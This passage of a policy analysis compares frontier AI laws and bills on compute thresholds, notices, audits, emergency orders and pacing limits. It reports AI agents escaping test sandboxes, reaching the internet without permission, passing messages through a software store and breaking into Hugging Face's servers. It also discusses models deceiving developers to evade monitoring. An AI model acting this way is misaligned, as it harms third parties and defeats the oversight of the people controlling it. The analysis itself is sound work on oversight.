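Renting chips to a developer does not make a cloud provider a frontier developer under the state laws, though many of the biggest providers, including Google and Amazon, may qualify because they also train large models. The distinction between renting out chips and training models would have mattered for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on Microsoft's computers.

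Two earlier measures addressed cloud providers' duties, though neither is in force. President Biden's executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It would be unfair to hold a cloud provider responsible for a model it can't inspect, but a law could reasonably require it to keep the usage records that compute accounting depends on.

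Start-ups that do research for a frontier company create the most awkward loophole. Suppose a developer spends $1.3 billion a year on research, then pays an independent start-up to do $400 million of that work. If the law counts only the developer's own computing and salaries, its total falls to $900 million, below SB 27's threshold. The affiliate rules in the state laws would not apply, because the developer does not control the start-up.

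Lifland and colleagues also describe a version of this loophole that works even if the developer stays covered. A start-up could use the developer's best models for AI research without being subject to SB 27's limits, and the developer could then obtain the results. Lawmakers could address this by counting work that others do on a developer's behalf, including work done in exchange for early access to its models. It would be much harder to deal with a start-up that makes a discovery independently and later sells it.

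Illinois's law has a related gap. Unlike California's, it says that giving a model to a third party mainly for research on the model does not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore share an unreleased model with outside researchers without publishing the report required for deployment. This helps safety testing, because developers don't have to delay outside tests until their documents are ready, but it also makes such partnerships less visible.

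### OpenAI in 2022

OpenAI had two of the figures these tests need, and outsiders have estimated the rest. According to the documents Fortune reported on, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022 and costs of about $545 million, excluding staff share options. The costs included about $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, while Stanford University's AI Index later estimated the computing alone at about $78 million.

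The table applies each rule as if it had been in force in 2022, using 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

| Rule | GPT-3 meets the compute test? | GPT-4 meets the compute test? | OpenAI meets the company test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No | Yes | No test | GPT-4 covered once intended for the European market |
| Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No test | Not covered |
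| California SB 1047 | No | No | No test | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No, revenue too low | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | No, revenue too low | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No, revenue too low | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | No | No, revenue too low for the upper tiers | Not covered |
| California SB 27 | No | Yes | No, about half the required spending | Not covered |
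| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No test | No test | No, about half the required spending | Not covered |

The revenue test in the Great American AI Act draft would very probably have excluded OpenAI too. One other bill, in the Illinois General Assembly, might have covered GPT-4. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish safety plans, and it defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. GPT-4 would have qualified if most of the cost Altman mentioned was for computing, but not on Stanford's estimate.

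The compute results don't depend on the exact estimate, since GPT-4 was well clear of both thresholds.

The results for companies are also clear, except for OpenAI's, which depends on whether Microsoft, a heavy investor, counted as its affiliate. Microsoft would not have counted, because an affiliate has to have control and OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company. If it had counted, its revenue of about $198 billion in its 2022 financial year would have exceeded the threshold in the state laws' revenue test hundreds of times over. A large investor's revenue is excluded if the investor lacks control, even if it also supplies the computers.

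In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. On that forecast, its revenue would not have made it a large developer under the state laws until January 2025, almost two and a half years after it finished training GPT-4. OpenAI grew faster than it expected, but a new company generally trains its first major model before it has much to sell, so a revenue test is least likely to cover it when oversight of training would matter most.

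It would be a mistake to conclude from the compute columns that the 10^26 threshold is badly designed. Lawmakers chose it after GPT-4 had come out, and meant it for the next generation of models. The test is whether lawmakers working in the same way a few years earlier would have covered GPT-4. The 10^26 threshold is about 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. If a legislature had set a threshold 4.8 times above GPT-3 in 2020, it would have been:

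4.8 × 3.14 × 10^23 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4 would have exceeded that threshold by a factor of 14. If the legislature had waited until Google published PaLM in 2022, the same method would have given a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, which GPT-4 would still have exceeded.

A revenue test does worse in the same exercise. OpenAI had only just begun selling access to its models in 2020, and a revenue threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered thousands of ordinary software companies. A spending test could have worked, but only with a threshold of around $500 million or less in 2022, half the amount proposed by SB 27 and by Ball and Ramakrishnan.

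SB 53 partly addresses the problem of thresholds going out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to pass them before the next company in OpenAI's position finished training.

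## Notice, testing and approval: what a covered developer must do

The lightest duty a law can give a developer is to tell the government that it plans a large training run, and the heaviest is to wait for permission. Most laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 fall between these. They differ in when each duty applies, who checks the developer's work and what happens if it falls short.

### Notice of a training run

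President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the earliest notice. A company that was developing a model above the threshold, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its red-team tests, even if it didn't plan to release the model. The order gave officials no power to stop a run. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which someone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

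Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, developers would have filed a notice each quarter. Officials would then have sent them a list of questions to answer within 30 days. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers know the size of a run before it begins, so the two weeks usually start when they plan it. If the two weeks had started only when GPT-4 reached the threshold, on about day 45 of training, OpenAI might have given notice as late as about day 59. Counting from the plan, the notice could have been due before training started, provided OpenAI already meant to offer the model in Europe.

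The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It can go on training while the Commission considers this. If it fails to notify at all, the maximum fine is:

the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The fixed amount applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, so the fixed amount would have been about half of its revenue that year. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

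A notice can't tell a regulator whether the model will be dangerous, but it does tell officials when to have testers ready.

### Safety plans and incident reports

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. California does not require developers to announce a training run.

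The law also requires the framework to deal with risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public doesn't see these summaries.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write better rules later.

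This works only if the disclosures contain something worth checking. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI regulation at the Institute for Law & AI, finds in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that they can contain very little detail. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

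New York and Illinois have passed similar laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois's law adds outside audits. New York's gives the state's financial regulator some power to write more detailed rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate Californian software companies as precisely as the federal Commerce Department could.

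The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under California's law, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The main incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act draft dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out deception.

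The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so California's law would have required a report only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. That is doubtful because, although the agents used a software store as a message board without permission, their target was another company's servers.

The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a wider definition of an incident, which includes any loss of control or theft of weights, with or without an injury, as well as deception. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A continuing violation can cost up to $1 million a day.

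One of OpenAI's teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. If this bill had been in force and the OpenAI prototype was above 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to report the access by about the start of June, provided it counted as a loss of control. That was weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI's staff decided after the alarm of 27 June that the evaluation could continue. A duty to report doesn't help much if the people who see the warning don't recognise it as an incident. The bill should define the term to include some events that take little judgement to recognise, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be closed.

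### European enforcement and the research exemption

In Europe, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must file documents, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives more detail on these duties. For example, it gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

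The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

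The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. OpenAI's case is the simplest, because it was testing the prototype and never intended to release it.

The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had set up a closed exercise that went wrong, so the Commission would seem to have a weak case for applying this exclusion, even though the agents attacked real servers.

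A better argument is that the duties to assess and reduce risk cover a model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with pretraining. If a developer later sells a model that broke into other companies' systems during testing, those break-ins are part of the risk it must assess and reduce. This argument could help the Commission apply the duties to the Claude models that Anthropic put on the European market. It doesn't cover an OpenAI prototype that stays in the laboratory, unless the company used it for work essential to a product.

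The exemption makes sense for a university experiment or a small trial model, but much less for a model that can break into other companies' computer systems. Legislators could fix this by removing the exemption for models above a compute threshold.

### Outside auditors

A developer that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before internal use as well as before release (ARI, 2026).

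Illinois's law already provides for outside audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects this to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but such standards hardly exist in a field this new. Bullock thinks that the provisions are well designed but that the state lacks the capacity to run a complicated technical programme.

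The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers it covers to hire an "independent verification organization", or IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department. Officials could revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence or its methods went out of date. They could also revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

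The process would work like this:

1. The IVO examines the developer's safeguards, including those for internal use, and reports at least every six months. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials read it.
2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is good enough.
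4. The developer sends the government its own report, with that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

The bill is less clear about what happens when the safeguards are not good enough. It sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or missing a deadline, but no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. Officials might be able to require corrections through regulations. Bullock found the same weakness in the preceding draft.

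An IVO would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, because that is the bill's test for acceptable safeguards. This would be very difficult. The test is close to the break-even calculation between delay and harm, in which serious estimates of the risk can differ by orders of magnitude, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

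Congress has not passed the bill, and the July version is still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since published a revised version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. The revised version also leaves stronger state laws in force.

### What the federal government requires now

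As of early December 2026, no Act of Congress requires an AI developer to report a training run, let outsiders test a model or get approval before releasing it. The executive order that President Trump signed in mid-2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Roll Call reported that the reviews are voluntary. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the reviews, which test how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

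The White House's SI (superintelligence) Force has since gone further, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. No frontier AI statute backs that deadline, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is likewise an agreement rather than an Act of Congress.

A company that ignored the White House would still be taking a risk. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Bullock argues that the order relied on powers not designed for AI, may have been legally questionable, and gave Anthropic no due process.

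A developer may feel that it needs the administration's consent for a release even if the law doesn't require approval. This is a poor substitute for a law for the public, because officials can pressure one company and not another, and don't have to publish their standard.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would replace this informal control with a licence. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and could not release it if it failed tests by independent organisations. They think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

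The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would apply earlier than the MONITOR Act, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

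The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts interpreted such a rule as strict liability, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that a particular employee had been careless. This is one of the few proposals that deal directly with the externality problem.

In a 2026 press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the sponsors also promised civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, and most of the other measures after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of the duties on developers would begin in July 2028. The draft also has provisions on the pace of development, which no earlier federal bill addressed directly.

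Testing before internal use would take far more staff than testing before release. Suppose an evaluation occupies one team for four weeks. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, which would need:

23 × 4 / 52 ≈ 1.8 teams

If developers trained ten internal versions for every model they released, and each version needed a full test, the government would need about 18 teams. The figures of four weeks and ten versions are invented, but developers do make many variants, and a regulator would have to decide which ones differ enough to need a new test.

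A testing requirement without enough staff to carry it out leads to either long delays or superficial tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, saying that the requirement in a proposed testing framework would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It also suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

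I find that convincing for a small number of major releases. For frequent internal versions, it would be more practical to have resident inspectors monitor continuously and to require a full test only when a model is substantially more capable.

### Emergency orders and Anthropic's draft

Some bills would let developers go ahead without approval but give the government power to stop a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would also have to build the technical means to comply. That requirement is sensible because a company without those means couldn't carry out the order.

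The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, though a court could set it aside later. It would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by adjusting the weights.

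In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's standard for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

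Those numbers sound high, but they are not unusual. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with the same figures. The important difference is in who decides. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything:

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's October draft |
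|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court gets involved | After the order takes effect | Before any order |
| Who can be an outside evaluator | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |

The court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order might cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing one. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to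 stop than it is under existing law.

Anthropic had reason to want protection because it lost a product overnight in June, and a judge who hears both sides is a safeguard against an official with a grudge. But the FRONTIER Act also allows a challenge in court, and in an emergency it seems better to pause the model for a few days and argue afterwards. More than 50 people could die if a necessary order is delayed, which is worse than a developer losing some revenue to a mistaken one.

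Hashim praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. The company's head of federal affairs admitted that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

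Both bills reserve emergency powers for rare, extreme cases, a limitation that no change of procedure would fix. The Hugging Face break-in did nowhere near $1 billion in damage, and officials who had seen the early warnings in May or June would have struggled to prove an imminent catastrophe. The ordinary duties therefore have to cover all less severe cases.

### Checking a developer's report

All of these duties depend on information from the developer, which may be wrong or incomplete. For a training run, a regulator can ask for the number of weights, tokens, chips and days. It can then estimate the total compute twice, once from the weights and tokens and once from the chips and days. If the two estimates differ widely, the developer has to explain why.

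The hardware also limits how many operations a training run could have used. At peak speed, GPT-4's reported 25,000 chips could have done at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. If OpenAI had reported only 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, the chips would have averaged 14% of their peak speed. That would be suspiciously low for a large run, but OpenAI could have replied that some chips were being used for other work. The regulator would then need the usage records, from the cloud provider if possible.

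This check was more effective in 2022 than it is now. Lee calculates that by late 2025 a single data centre could do 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 2% of that centre's monthly capacity, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 24%. A regulator might notice the larger run in the records but could easily mistake the smaller one for ordinary customer traffic.

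Training also leaves evidence in the form of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save regularly so they can restart after a fault. An inspector could pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the later one. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently.

The inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments in the record are false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

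1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of a training run's segments are false, checking 60 segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the run had 10,000 equal segments, this would take 0.6% of the original computing. For GPT-4 that is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. So even a light check of a large run takes a lot of computing, and the regulator would probably have to do it on the developer's own machines.

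Repeating segments of a reported run can show that it took place as described, but can't reveal a run that the developer left out of its report or later training on a separate copy of the weights. To learn of these, a regulator depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak. Bullock argues that whistleblower laws should protect staff who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law. The Great American AI Act draft protected only those who reported a violation of federal law, so it would be little use to an engineer worried about a dangerous but legal training run.

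A safety claim is harder to check than the number of operations in a training run. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test and got a certain score, but judging whether it was the right test takes expertise that the government mostly lacks. This is why the bills rely so much on auditors.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can train a powerful model and never offer it to anyone. The duties differ greatly in whether they would cover such a model, assuming the developer and the model are large enough:

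| Duty | Would it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|
| Notice under Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Yes, from the planning stage |
| Notice and testing under the EU AI Act | Only if internal use counts as putting the model on the market |
| California's report on a new model | No |
| California's safety framework and internal-risk summaries | Yes |
| Outside assessments under the July FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers |
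| Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act | Yes, including during training |
| MONITOR Act licence | No |
| SAFE AI Act tests | Yes, before internal use |
| Blocking under Anthropic's draft | Yes, once the model is in use and a court agrees |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest of the bills about release, but it would do the least to limit scaling, because a developer that failed to get a licence could keep the model and use it to build the next one.

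The SAFE AI Act would close most of that gap, but it might still have missed the OpenAI prototype, whose agents got online during training and attacked Hugging Face during a test. If "internal deployment" means using a model for the company's own work, both events happened before the government would have had to test the model. Evaluators already working inside OpenAI might have noticed the trouble in May, but only if the law let them monitor training, not just examine finished models.

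## Limits on the pace of capability growth

Notices, tests and audits can make training safer, but a developer that complies with all of them may still improve its models as fast as it can. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit how fast models improve, an approach their supporters call pacing. Most of these proposals respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one.

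Automated AI research was a remote prospect when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and it is much less remote now. The blog Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days they improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. This single project doesn't show when AI research might become fully automatic. The evidence is less clear on research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

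### California's cap on research computing

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of its computing that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and make the developer wait before using a new model for that research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research. The bill, as introduced in December 2026, leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

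According to Lifland and colleagues, the cap covers training, experiments and running AI agents. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. California's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing for safety.

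The rule itself is a simple fraction:

research computing / total computing ≤ cap

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for research, and faces a rule that caps research at 40% of its total. It can cut research to 40 units, or it can keep all 60 and expand its total to 150, using the extra 50 to serve customers. The cap therefore slows the developer's research only if it can't find both more chips and more customers.

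Growth in computing weakens the cap in the same way. Kumar and Manning expected the world's AI computing to grow about fourfold a year. If a developer grows at that rate, a cap that halves its research computing sets it back about six months, after which it has as much research computing as it had before the cap. To keep research computing constant, officials would have to lower a 40% cap to about 28% after one quarter, 20% after two and 10% after a year. Quarterly adjustment is therefore essential, and the state would need the resolve to keep tightening the cap.

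Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has doubts about caps set as a fraction. One good reason for doubt is that such a cap is easiest to meet for a company that already has a big business, while a newcomer with few customers has little to do with its chips except research.

SB 27 measures operations and also lets each company choose how to count them. Chips can do about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one. If a company used half its chips for research in the 16-bit format and half to serve customers in the 8-bit format, it could report that only a third of its operations went to research. Counting chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, would be harder to manipulate.

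The bill would not require independent checks of the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator could not audit them before then. Until that date, the cap may mostly constrain companies that report honestly. Lifland and colleagues list weak checking among the bill's faults. The attorney general could seek daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

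Neither limit applies to models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less, which is a more serious gap. Training methods improve quickly, so Lifland and colleagues think a new small model could probably already beat the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. A company could then avoid the wait by using small models for its AI research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

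That seems right. The exemption isn't needed to protect small companies, since SB 27 covers only the biggest spenders. The exemption does save the companies it covers from tracking every minor experiment, but a much lower threshold would do that too.

### How waiting periods work

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for research. Under SB 27, the period runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers, or run it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to make material improvements to frontier designs or training methods.

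Each update to the weights would restart the required period, so a developer would probably freeze one version for its researchers and keep training a copy.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of this kind, lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days, as one of five principles for federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and pacing the frontier more generally. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

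Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. It will not use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after that model is trained. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees and could notice a breach. But the company decides which models advance the frontier, and no law requires it to continue.

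Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its work on alignment, or making models behave as intended (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

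### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and all of its research depends on the newest one. If it must wait w days before using each new model, then:

generations per year = 365 / (120 + w)

With no wait the developer produces about 3.0 generations a year. A 14-day wait reduces this to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7.

This overstates the effect, because the researchers can keep working with the previous model. Say that they work at a fraction s of full speed while they wait. In w days they get through s × w days' worth of work, so each generation loses only the remainder:

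generations per year = 365 / (120 + (1 − s) × w)

If the older model allows 80% of full speed, a 90-day wait costs 18 days per generation.

| Wait | Generations a year if research stops during the wait | Generations a year if research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The 80% is invented, but a more detailed forecast supports the same conclusion. Gould and Bostock added the waits to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation. Both delays are still far shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might add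 in his first essay on the subject, in September.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait much more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei would slow the car to 85 km/h when it should be stopped.

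The best reply is that a wait between generations matters more as research speeds up. If automation cut a generation from 120 days to 30, and research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations per year from about 12 to 8, a loss of a third, compared with a tenth when a generation takes 120 days. Falling back on older models during the wait would also help researchers less, because a model only two weeks old could already be far behind. A limit on pace should work this way, slowing research little in ordinary times and more in an emergency.

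A 14-day wait is too short to slow AI much at present, and Amodei himself calls it a small first step. It could still be useful if somebody tests the model during that time. Lorica, who is sceptical of most pacing rules, thinks short delays to finish safety tests are reasonable. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research, because public use may not show what the model would do with a laboratory's own research tools and training systems. A rule could make the wait last until specified tests are complete, with a minimum number of days.

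### Bounds on growth in the SAFE AI Act

SB 27 limits the inputs to research. The draft SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026, could also limit the growth in capabilities that results. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", in wording quoted by Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which they think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

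A bound on inputs could work like this. CAISI picks a growth factor g, and a developer's largest training run in any year may use at most g times as much computing as its largest the year before:

C(this year) ≤ g × C(last year)

A developer can calculate the increase in training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the chips. But a limit on that increase, like a fixed compute threshold, would miss improvements that come from better methods.

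A bound on capabilities would count those improvements, but only after the developer had made them. If a finished model scored above the bound, the developer could lock it away or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer would do better to test at checkpoints during the run and stop when the score approached the bound. Imprecise scores would be a problem too. If the bound were ten points a year on Epoch AI's index, the six-point uncertainty in GPT-5.3 Codex's score would be more than half of the allowed increase.

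The two kinds of bound could support each other, with a firm limit on computing and a review whenever test scores rise unusually fast. Their effectiveness would depend largely on how much authority CAISI had to set the numbers, and on whether it had the staff to argue with the companies about them.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, before either bill existed, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the American government to slow American AI companies. They had worked on the ideas for less than a week and called them tentative.

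The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would only have to confirm that the chips were doing nothing else. Taken literally, this requirement would also stop safety experiments, and the group sees it as a stopgap.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing for certain uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. If both are shares of the total, at most 5% is left for everything else, including training more capable models. Outside auditors with extensive access would check how the computing is divided, and the government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums.

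A third approach would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after it finished training. If a developer still produced a new generation every 120 days, its research models would be two or three generations behind its best. The delay would slow research and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to suit its own aims.

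The group's ideal is a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. A developer could then move faster with a strong safety case, or choose a less efficient but safer method. Their example of a limit is less than 1% existential risk per month. That sounds strict, but a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a total risk of:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Few people would accept such odds if they saw the yearly figure. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

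In August, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo advised choosing either the minimum shares or the restriction on newer models. By December it had come to think that a cap and a wait combine well, because the cap slows companies immediately and the wait does more once AI has taken over the research. The group hopes, quite optimistically, that SB 27 might gain a year or so, but fears it will come too late. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI researcher better than any human is May 2027, one month after SB 27's limits would begin.

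### A treaty to stop the growth

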